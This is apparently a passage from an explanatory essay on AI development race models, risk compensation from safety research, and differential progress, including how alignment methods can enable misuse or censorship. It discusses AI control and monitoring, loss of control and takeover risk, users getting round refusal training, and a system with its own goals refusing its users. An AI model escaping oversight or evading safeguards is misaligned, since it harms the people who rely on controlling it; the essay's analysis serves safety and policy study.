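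A safety improvement can also raise total risk in the model of Trager and his colleagues. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires the restrictive assumptions that the improvement works at every level of performance and that a particular formula decides who wins. That judgment is about the kind of risk that the improvement reduces. Total risk rises more easily in the constructed example with misuse, because misuse is a separate danger that grows with performance.

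The boundary may also move, because a safety improvement could help researchers build more capable systems. The model leaves this out. If it happens, Modeling Cooperation expects some compensation, though less than when companies are far from the boundary. The omission is serious for alignment, because an AI that does what its users want is also a more useful product, as RLHF showed.

#### Whether the trade-off exists

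Nobody has measured the safety-performance curve that these results depend on. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers have only a limited understanding of how safety and performance trade off in language models. There are a few examples, such as training that makes an assistant less harmful but also less helpful, but they don't show how much performance a company could gain by accepting a little more risk.

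Safety researchers try to make the trade-off between safety and performance as mild as possible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a design in which AI agents explain their reasoning in a form people can read, which may slow them down. Researchers usually recommend improving the safe design's performance and measuring the remaining performance loss in conditions close to real use. In the race models, reducing the trade-off can lead to risk compensation.

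The trade-off can also be absent or reversed. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) call the performance a developer gives up for safety a "safety tax". They point out that the tax may be negative when only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

In their model, firms buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Cheaper computing helps with both, but it makes two identical firms safer only if safety doesn't become too hard to achieve as performance rises. If safety and performance respond equally well to extra computing, cheaper computing lowers safety when, for the same safety spending, a 1% gain in performance reduces safety by more than 1%. A large enough subsidy to a single firm works better because its rivals can no longer compete, so the firm can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may only intensify the race.

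### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

Firms in these models make a single decision, whereas *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed at any moment while watching each other. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability work so that safety work or institutions can keep up. They study when profit-seeking firms would pace voluntarily.

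Each firm develops AI at a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold marks the level of capability that is free of risk. It rises at a constant speed g, strictly between 0 and 1, which the firms cannot affect. The threshold may stand for the state of alignment research or for how well institutions have prepared.

While the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Once it exceeds the threshold, both firms face a hazard (a chance of disaster per unit of time) that stays the same or grows with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the hazard until the threshold rises to the capability of the existing system.

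A firm's profit grows at a rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a rate β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh study two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to wait for it.

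#### The two cutoffs

In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. If two firms are level at the threshold and both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) with no risk. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard. A joint race is worth more than joint pacing if the extra growth, (1 − g)(α − β), exceeds λ. Permanent pacing then breaks down, because either firm can start racing and get at least the payoff of a joint race.

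The second cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race no matter what. Suppose this firm is slightly ahead and at the threshold. If it slows down for a while, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, but it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and the rival does not slow down in return. The firm therefore slows down only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

If the hazard λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria, and what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do. If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

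In a worked example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9, which lies between them. For firms that are level, pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing together is worth 0.34. Even so, a firm with a small lead over a rival determined to race does best to race immediately, which gives it 0.3448, compared with 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival draws level and then races.

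The pacing pattern also holds only near the threshold. If capability is far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because a long wait would sacrifice too much growth and the leader would still face the hazard for most of that time.

#### Two opposite effects of safety progress

Fudenberg and Koh show that a higher hazard and a faster-moving threshold both favour pacing. Safety research can therefore weaken the case for pacing by lowering the hazard, or strengthen it by making the threshold move faster.

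With the figures above, suppose the hazard beyond the threshold is a constant 1.2. That is above the upper cutoff of 1, so the firms can pace and run no risk. If researchers then find a way to limit accidents and the hazard falls to 0.4, it is below the lower cutoff, and permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium. If the firms race, they face a 55% chance of disaster within two units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability.

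If researchers instead speed up safe development from g = 0.5 to g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A hazard of 0.4 is now high enough to rule out unconditional racing, because a firm gains little by racing when it could advance almost as fast safely.

One discovery might both lower the hazard and move the threshold. Better monitoring of an AI that its makers can't align probably lowers the hazard, while a method that keeps working as systems become more capable moves the threshold. By this reasoning, alignment research that scales is much less likely to encourage a race than a patch that makes an unsafe system somewhat safer.

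If a single breakthrough raises the threshold, firms in the pacing pattern race to the new threshold and then slow down again. They run no risk of the modelled disaster on the way, but they reach greater capability sooner, and any danger of misuse that comes with it also arrives sooner.

The benefit of a faster threshold depends on how the hazard rises as capability moves past the threshold. A faster threshold reduces the reward for racing, but it also makes racing less dangerous, because a racing firm outruns the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the smaller reward matters more, assuming the hazard doesn't rise ever more steeply with distance. If the hazard rises linearly, some races remain possible even when safety moves almost as fast as capability.

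Much of the result depends on two other assumptions. First, the threshold rises by itself, so firms cannot neglect safety research to save money. Second, a disaster harms the firms only by ending their profits. They would find pacing easier if they also cared about losses to society. Under this assumption, a misuse disaster that left their profits intact would give them no reason to slow down, so the model is more relevant to loss of control than to an operator's abuse of obedient AI.

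#### Hidden capabilities

Companies test and use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that the rival sees the capability only once it is deployed. A firm that stops pacing can then race unnoticed for a period L and build a lead of L(1 − g). With a six-month lag and g = 0.5, that lead is worth three months of racing.

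Pacing fails with even a short lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. In between, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same profit figures, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. If safety research cuts the hazard to 0.6, the maximum drops to about 0.09. A lower hazard thus makes secrecy more damaging, even where it doesn't rule out pacing.

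Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from revealing their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Knowledge increased the danger in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, but here firms can react to what they learn. A firm that sees its rival slowing down has a reason to slow down too, and a firm has less to gain from suddenly speeding up if it expects its rival to notice.

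### When stopping is final

An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops developing can never start again, and that the danger comes from developing the technology and not from using it. Once both firms have stopped, there is no further risk, and they go on earning from what they have built.

In this model, a firm keeps going as long as the proportional increase in its profits from another step exceeds the hazard of taking it. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. That point depends on the hazard, so the model can also show what happens when safety gets cheaper.

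Suppose, with invented numbers, that profits grow at a proportional rate of 0.4 per step and that the hazard at step t is 0.1t. Development ends at step 4, where the hazard also reaches 0.4, and the chance of a disaster by then is 55%. If research halves the hazard at every step, development continues to step 8 and the chance of a disaster rises to 80%.

Here the research increases the risk it was meant to reduce, which Modeling Cooperation thought unlikely. This happens because profits keep growing exponentially, so going further is always worth a great deal. If the technology gave no further profit after step 4, the same research would cut the risk from 55% to 33%. Rivalry does not cause the increase in this case, since a firm with no competitor would stop at the same step.

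Rivalry matters much more if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Each firm may then expect that if it stops, its rival will keep racing for too long, and both can end up racing until disaster is certain. Doubts about the rival have a similar effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops, although both would rather stop at once if the other did. If the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever.

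Faster detection can even do harm at moderate levels of trust. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going until it has confirmation. If both firms do this, neither stops early. Stopping immediately becomes a stable outcome again only when detection is faster still.

### Three laboratories and the White House Accord

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applied a race model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, contains no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development.

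Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of new AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the stakes of all three. Safety researchers accumulate knowledge that lowers the hazard of a catastrophe at every later stage.

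In Gan's baseline, three racing laboratories spend half their computing on capability research. Takeoff lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same capability research share for all three, the best share for them collectively would be 0.06%. Takeoff would then last 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

The gap arises because a laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds but keeps the advantage of arriving early. It accepts another month of delay only if that cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas a cut of 0.0025 is enough under the common rule. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the contest for the prize.

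#### How much of the safety gain survives

Gan also changes how much safety knowledge each month of research yields, while leaving everything else as it was.

| Safety yield compared with baseline | Catastrophe risk if research stays at 50% of computing | Research share the laboratories choose | Catastrophe risk after they adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
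| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

More productive safety research makes the laboratories go faster, but the added speed offsets only 26–34% of the safety gain. Doubling the yield of safety research shortens takeoff from 18 months to 14.6 and still cuts the risk by 31 percentage points. The offset is partial because doing more research to go faster saves less and less time, and because a laboratory can't use more than its whole computing budget.

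The first row shows that when the yield of safety research falls by a quarter, laboratories race harder instead of becoming more careful. Delay is valuable only because researchers learn something useful while they wait. If they learn little, waiting mainly prolongs the time spent with dangerous systems. With no safety learning, even laboratories under a common rule would not slow down in this model. Laboratories may therefore wait because they expect progress on alignment, and a lack of progress could remove that reason.

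#### What the accord changes

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up as before. The audits could make laboratories spend more on safety. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would put all their remaining computing into capability research, leaving none for customers. With the same 25% safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

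A laboratory cannot reduce the risk much alone. If one cuts its research to the coordinated level, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves.

Like Armstrong and his colleagues, Gan finds that more competitors mean more danger. The risk is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four. Ideal open source would lower the risk, because if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But Gan counts only catastrophes in which an AI's makers cannot control it, so the calculation leaves out what other people might do with the published findings. It also leaves out dangers after takeoff ends, including those from obedient AI.

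The size of these effects depends heavily on Gan's starting figures. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing on research, which means the model can't show whether real companies race this hard or why. If the risk starts at 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for less of the difference. Laboratories in the model also pick one research share and keep to it, so they can't respond to each other over time as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do.

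### An experiment with people

All these models assume that firms calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other to develop a technology.

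In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. Against a safe rival, an unsafe choice earned 2.4 units and a safe choice earned 1. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units.

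Winners and players who tied could lose everything they had earned in a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of unsafe choices they had made, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance. Comparing the three groups gives a rough test of risk compensation, since lowering the maximum has much the same effect as lowering k in the constructed example.

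Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution in the 90% group than in the 60% group, but found practically no difference. People whose choices were a third less dangerous did not take more risks, so they kept the whole safety gain. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that players did not behave as their first model predicted. This group differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to a chart caption, the 10% group made fewer unsafe choices, while the signs in the statistical analysis and the discussion imply that it made more.

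Even if the players in the 10% group did take more risks, they could not have undone the improvement. A player who chose unsafe in every round could not go any faster, and the setback risk could not exceed 10%. Because the game limits performance in this way, it cannot produce the complete compensation of the two-firm example at that level.

The researchers also measured people's appetite for risk beforehand by asking them about gambles, but it did not predict their choices. The rival's previous move was a much better predictor. In one of the main analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move.

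The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, falling behind. When both players had just chosen safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe. This effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen unsafe, being ahead no longer had this effect and may have had the reverse. In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, even the effect of the rival's last move fell slightly short of significance (p = 0.057).

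They present these patterns as exploratory associations, not proof that one move causes the next, and their statistical models explain little of the variation between choices. The setback in the game hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the race models ends everyone's profits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the result of a real race, and the experiment included none of them. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment does not show how often they would have chosen unsafe development without one.

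## Differential progress: choosing which research to speed up

Researchers choose between many kinds of work, and funders choose whom to pay, but the race models mostly treat safety research as a single quantity. Differential progress means speeding up protective research relative to dangerous research, so that protection arrives first. The idea is attractive if people can tell the two apart, which is unusually difficult in alignment.

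### From city walls to coceleration

People pursued differential progress long before it had that name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg counts the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in ancient China, among the earliest to try it. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical.

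The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper, according to *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024). His fuller 2019 definition, quoted in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), is that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks "posed by nature or by other technologies".

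Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technology to knowledge in general. They defined "differential intellectual progress" as prioritizing risk-reducing progress over risk-increasing progress. For AI, this means scientific, philosophical and technical work on safety should outpace work on capability. Brian Tomasik quoted their definition in his 2013 essay *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. He wanted to ease the AI arms race so that developers would take fewer risks and have more time to prevent suffering. He also suggested broader measures, such as making people more philosophically sophisticated.

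In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, including Sandberg, presented the idea to responsible innovation researchers as changing the relative timing of technologies. They distinguished three kinds of protective technology. For coal power, a chimney filter is a safety technology, a sea wall against rising water is a defensive technology, and a solar panel is a substitute.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the idea into a political position in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, or defensive accelerationism. Unlike accelerationists who want to speed up all technology, Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software. He prefers defences that work without a powerful central authority. This matters for the dangers that alignment doesn't remove, since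 a defence that only a government can operate doesn't protect people from that government.

Nielsen proposed "coceleration" in December 2024 as an alternative to stopping AI or speeding it up regardless of risk. He defines it as developing both safety and capability, provided safety stays sufficiently well supplied. When he began studying AI safety 18 months earlier, he had instinctively favoured slowing down. By December he thought coceleration was worth working out in detail, though he did not claim that anyone knew how to achieve it.

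### Relative speed and order of arrival

Muehlhauser and Salamon compare the speeds of safety and capability research, while coceleration requires enough safety at every moment. The definitions differ because safety research can move faster than capability research and still finish too late.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool for designing deadly viruses will be ready in 8 years and a defence against them in 12, leaving the world unprotected for four years. If funders speed up work on the defence by 20%, it will be ready in 10 years, which halves the unprotected period. If they speed it up by 60%, it will be ready in 7.5 years, six months before the tool. Slowing work on the tool by a third would make both arrive in year 12, without any extra work on the defence.

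More generally, let P be the number of years until the protection arrives at present speeds and D the number of years until the danger does. If people multiply the speed of the protective work by a and that of the dangerous work by b, the protection arrives first when P/a is smaller than D/b, or equivalently when

a/b > P/D.

In the example, P/D is 1.5, so the protective work has to speed up by more than 50% relative to the dangerous work to finish first.

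The factor b matters because protective research often helps the dangerous kind as well. If the research that speeds up the defence by 60% also speeds up the tool by 20%, a/b is only 1.33. The tool arrives after 6 years and 8 months, and the defence arrives 10 months later, which is much better than a gap of four years. But the tool also arrives 16 months sooner, which does harm if something else, such as a treaty, has to be ready before the tool arrives.

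The order in which technologies are developed can determine how dangerous they are. Nielsen gives the example of intercontinental missiles, which would pose a different threat if somebody had built an effective missile shield before several countries deployed them in large numbers. For some dangers, there may be no defence to speed up. Nielsen's extreme example is a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on Earth, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He finds it more plausible that somebody could one day build self-replicating nanomachines that are easy to make and hard to stop. Against dangers with no defence, only the part of Bostrom's definition about slowing harmful technologies would help.

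### Why alignment is a hard case

In Sandbrink and his colleagues' scheme, alignment looks like a safety technology for AI. That classification is right if the danger is an AI system that acts against its operators. But if the danger is the operators, alignment research speeds up the development of part of the dangerous technology, because operators have little use for a weapon they can't control. In the inequality above, the same research raises a for one danger and b for another.

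Many engineers count training a model to refuse harmful requests as alignment, and this does protect against misuse. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) adds a biological example to Nielsen's earlier doubts that such protection lasts. Researchers trained Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, on genetic sequences from about 128,000 genomes but left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. As a result, the model rated real human viruses as biologically implausible and was extremely poor at generating them.

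But the Arc Institute released the model and its training code openly, so anyone with the skill can train it further on the missing viruses. Nielsen expects this to be quick and easy, and the model's makers warned that further training might get round their precaution. Companies have a good commercial reason to try, because gene therapies need viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system.

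Nielsen compares building a safe AI system to building a safe match. Societies control fire with building codes, better materials, alarms and inspections, and in 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. He calls the equivalent work for AI "external alignment", because it makes the world outside the system safer. He thinks it is slower and more expensive than technical alignment, and that the market pays for less of it.

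The comparison is unfair to AI companies in one respect. A match manufacturer cannot watch what customers do with its matches, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users and cut them off. Nielsen answers that such control will not last, because the know-how spreads. GPT-3 seemed huge and expensive in 2020, and four years later many freely available models were far better. His answer is more convincing about the long term, since criminals can wait for a cheaper model, than about the next few years.

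### Alignment methods one by one

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine which alignment methods make misuse more likely. They consider AGI capable enough that either the system or the people who control it could take power from the rest of humanity.

They don't think alignment by definition increases the risk of misuse. An aligned system follows the goals of some group, whose members can use it against everyone else. But if the group includes everyone whose interests matter, there are no outsiders. Alignment can also be partial, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a dictator's long-term plan.

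A system's alignment with its group can also be "static", meaning that it shares the group's current goals, or "dynamic", meaning that it continues to share the group's goals as they change. A dynamically aligned system is easier to misuse because its owners can turn it to a new purpose, but a statically aligned one becomes misaligned if its owners change their minds.

Whether alignment raises the risk of misuse in practice therefore depends on how each method works and who can use it. The methods they examine differ considerably:

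- **Learning from feedback.** This group includes RLHF and constitutional AI, in which a language model guided by written principles replaces the human judges. Companies use these methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge that they raise the risk of misuse, because a helpful and honest model is more likely to pass on hazardous information. Training for harmlessness works against this, but users find ways round it, and a small amount of further training can cheaply undo it.
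- **Representation engineering.** Researchers identify the internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then insert it into the model to change its behaviour. The same procedure can make a model less honest. It requires access to the model's internal activity, so for now only its designers can use it, along with anyone who has stolen or downloaded the model.
- **Corrigibility.** A corrigible system lets people correct its goals. This allows its makers to repair mistakes, but it also allows whoever gains control to set it a new and harmful task.
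- **Robustness.** Research on robustness keeps a system's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. It need not raise the risk of misuse, since it does not give anyone a new way to change the system's goals, and it could stop users from tricking the system.

A highly capable system with firm goals of its own might also resist misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that developers would build one, because few people want an assistant that refuses to do what they ask. Corrigibility also tends to make a system less likely to resist misuse.

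Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose a research programme on AI control, meaning outside restraints such as monitoring. They see promise in control because it could reduce the risk of a takeover without requiring or creating more precise tools for steering AI. They also think control methods could use information about who is using a system, which would help against misuse.

They put particular weight on governance because it often reduces the risks of both AI takeover and catastrophic misuse. Calmer competition, compulsory outside assessments and clear liability for damage should make both less likely. They see no clear reason why a rule that reduces one risk would increase the other, though there are exceptions. Publishing a powerful model gives more people the chance to misuse it and makes it harder to keep aligned, but it also helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies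 from holding all the power.

They call this reasoning about mechanisms necessarily speculative. The evidence on today's misuse is mixed. In two studies they cite, groups planning a biological attack with a language model and the internet did not produce significantly more viable plans than groups with the internet alone. They also cite 2025 evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that newer models had become more useful for such work. They do not conclude that anyone should give up on alignment, which might be worth pursuing even if it always increased misuse, depending on the size of each effect.

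The argument for robustness is strong when the concern is misuse by criminal customers, but weak when it is misuse by the model's designers. If a government has trained a model to serve its own interests, robustness prevents citizens from talking the model out of serving them.

### The censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann (2026), writing as members of the alignment community, make a related argument about existing systems in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. They worry that governments and AI companies can use alignment methods to hide information or shape opinion. They accept that societies disagree about free speech, so they count a use as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a powerful few at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest it.

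A censor can intervene at three stages. Filtering the training data has the deepest effect, because the model never learns the missing facts, but it requires enormous computing power and control of the whole training process. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies were using keyword lists to filter out "problematic" material. Censorship can also spread by accident. Researchers have found that some Western models give less information when users write in Simplified Chinese, because censors have already filtered the available Chinese text.

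Censors can also shape a model after its basic training, which takes less computing power. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, and between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of the refusals concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The cheapest methods work while people are using the model, such as filtering its answers or giving it hidden instructions before each conversation. *Financial Times* journalists watched Yi-large, a Chinese model, give an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. xAI's Grok shifted politically after Elon Musk promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, apparently because the company had changed Grok's hidden instructions. One new instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", also led Grok to praise Hitler.

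Ball and Hackemann worry about alignment methods getting better because a more precise method might have shifted Grok's politics without a scandal. They point out that more accurate filters also make censorship more effective. Their argument makes robustness look less harmless than Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest. Ball and Hackemann also describe a view on which jailbreaks provide a kind of insurance, like the private networks that people in repressive countries use to get round internet blocks, so research that eliminates jailbreaks would remove that insurance.

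The cases show that censors use alignment methods, but they don't show how much alignment research has helped them. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can simply ban a model it dislikes, and that Western models are not available in China. Without good methods of control, Chinese users might have had fewer chatbots instead of less censored ones.

Ball and Hackemann still oppose halting alignment research. They cite reports of suicides linked to missing or faulty alignment, and they expect criminals and terrorists to make more use of models without safeguards. The harm from a misaligned system also grows as it acts with less human supervision. They want companies to open their alignment methods and data at least to independent auditors, and they want researchers to develop tests that can detect suppressed information without a company's cooperation.

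They also want many competing models, so that no single company or country can decide what people read. This is a sensible protection against censorship, but like some research methods, it can reduce one danger while increasing another, because in the race models more competitors usually mean more danger.

### Sorting research by danger

A single list of protective research would hide these conflicts. The table below gives the most likely direct effects of six kinds of research on three dangers. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

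| Research | AI acts against its operators | Customers or thieves misuse AI | Those in control of AI abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience training | Lowers the risk | Raises it if people can remove the refusals | Raises it |
| Robustness to misuse | Lowers it a little | Lowers it | May raise it |
| Interpretability | Lowers it | Little effect | Raises it if it helps owners steer the system |
| Verification tools | Little direct effect | Lowers it where they screen users | Lowers it if others can inspect the owners |
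| Tools for negotiation | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | Lowers it if rivals reach fair terms |
| Institutional research | Lowers it if rules slow a race | Lowers it | Lowers it if rules bind the powerful |

Interpretability is research on what happens inside a model, and it may let engineers detect a system that is misleading them. But it can also lead to ways of steering models. Representation engineering, which can change a model's behavior by altering its internal activity, grew out of methods for reading that activity. Researchers who want to improve detection without improving steering could concentrate on tools that report what a model is doing and do not change it, though they can't stop others from building on the results.

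#### Verification tools

Verification tools let one party check what another is doing, ideally without learning anything else. For example, some companies make synthetic DNA from genetic sequences that customers send them. Companies that do roughly 80% of this work belong to a consortium that screens orders against a database of dangerous pathogens.

Nielsen explains that the screening creates its own problems. The companies learn a great deal about their customers' plans, and a list of dangerous sequences would be useful to a terrorist. Researchers have proposed encrypting the customer's sequence during the check, so the screening service never sees it. The company would also keep an encrypted record that a third party could unlock if a new pandemic agent appeared, much as a judge grants a search warrant. Trusted experts could update the list of dangers without anybody else seeing it. A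 collaboration called SecureDNA has built a prototype with some of these features.

Scientists have proposed similar methods for nuclear inspections. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more, so an inspector could in principle confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it works. Similar tools for AI would let rivals check each other's promises without handing over their models. These tools would address the abuse of power, which obedience training makes worse, but would do little to stop an AI from turning on its makers.

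#### Negotiation and institutions

Negotiation tools help groups reach and keep a bargain. Nielsen mentions the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a method from economics for making shared decisions. Each participant reports how much an outcome is worth to it and pays for the cost its report imposes on the others, so nobody gains by exaggerating. A group of countries could use such a rule to decide whether to pay for a shared safety laboratory. It would work only if somebody could collect the payments, which is harder between governments than within a market. Better bargaining tools could also strengthen whichever side owns them, so they protect most reliably when all sides can use them.

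Institutional research studies what rules would make people supply enough safety. Nielsen discusses a danger tax, which would charge AI companies for the harm their products cause to people who neither make nor buy them. The rate would be hard to set. American estimates of the harm done by a tonne of carbon emissions were about $50 under Obama, under $10 under Trump and over $200 under Biden. The danger of an AI system is harder to price, because a system that seems safe may have harmful abilities that nobody has found. Nielsen suggests starting with narrower taxes, for instance on security vulnerabilities.

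He is also interested in whether societies can watch for catastrophic threats without becoming authoritarian. He calls this an idea of last resort, because surveillance gives power to the people who run it. The encrypted DNA checks show one way to limit that power, since the companies would keep records that they could not read on their own.

### What companies would pay for anyway

In 2024, while considering whether to join an AI company, Nielsen wanted a litmus test for companies that claimed to take safety seriously. His test was whether a company would give up growth now for safety that the market would not reward. He doubted that any leading company would pass. Two years later, OpenAI sacrificed some growth by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did so over faults that also made the model a worse product, so the decision is not a clear pass.

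The test is about companies, but a similar one can be applied to research. A project that a company would fund if it cared only about growth probably strengthens AI companies, while a project that no such company would fund is more likely to build capacity elsewhere, for example among regulators, auditors or the public.

Jailbreak resistance mostly strengthens AI companies, which already have reasons to pay for it because misuse brings bad publicity, lawsuits and stricter regulation. Encrypted screening and inspection tools help outsiders check a company or a government, and they don't make a chatbot more attractive to customers. Who benefits from interpretability research depends on who uses the results. A method for finding out why a model annoys customers helps its maker, while one that lets an outside auditor find hidden abilities also helps the public.

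This test shows who gains from research but not how valuable the research is. A method that would prevent loss of control is worth having even if companies would fund all the work on it. The test is more useful for deciding where an extra researcher or donation would add something the market won't supply.

### Whether anyone can steer research

One objection is that nobody can predict what research will lead to. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs for safety, and scientists took decades to discover that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Even experts can be badly wrong about their own subject. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they thought one of the forms of lithium in the bomb would be inert.

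The effects of research become easier to predict as it gets closer to use. Nobody could have sorted quantum mechanics into protective and dangerous parts, since it led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. But it is fairly safe to say that an encrypted pathogen list will do more for defence than a published one. The replacement of CFCs also shows how steering research can work. Du Pont, the largest producer, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade before it backed the worldwide switch to them. Nielsen wonders whether the treaty that ended CFCs would have succeeded if the company had opposed it.

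Nielsen argues that institutions influence which technologies people find, because the number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will never invent most of them. This is his reply to some people's view that steering is pointless because any possible technology will arrive anyway. His argument is good for distant technologies but weaker for better alignment, which several rich companies are pursuing at the same time.

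A more serious difficulty is that most methods serve several purposes. Defensive work trains experts and collects information that attackers can use. In 2001, anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists killed five people. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped investigate the attacks. Nielsen also quotes Kevin Esvelt's warning about a programme to find animal viruses that could cause pandemics and publish them in order of threat.

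Researchers can try to reduce the harms of their work by changing its details. They can keep a list secret, build a tool that reads a model but cannot steer it, or share results with auditors before companies get them. Where this isn't possible, they have to compare the benefits with the harms. For alignment, nobody has reliable figures for either, so two careful people can disagree about whether to speed up the same method.

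Companies may also undo differential progress by moving their own staff. Suppose a company wants 100 people's worth of work on jailbreak resistance, and university researchers publish results equivalent to the work of 30. The company can then keep only 70 of its own people on jailbreak resistance and move the other 30 to capability research, so the university's work has in effect added 30 people to it.

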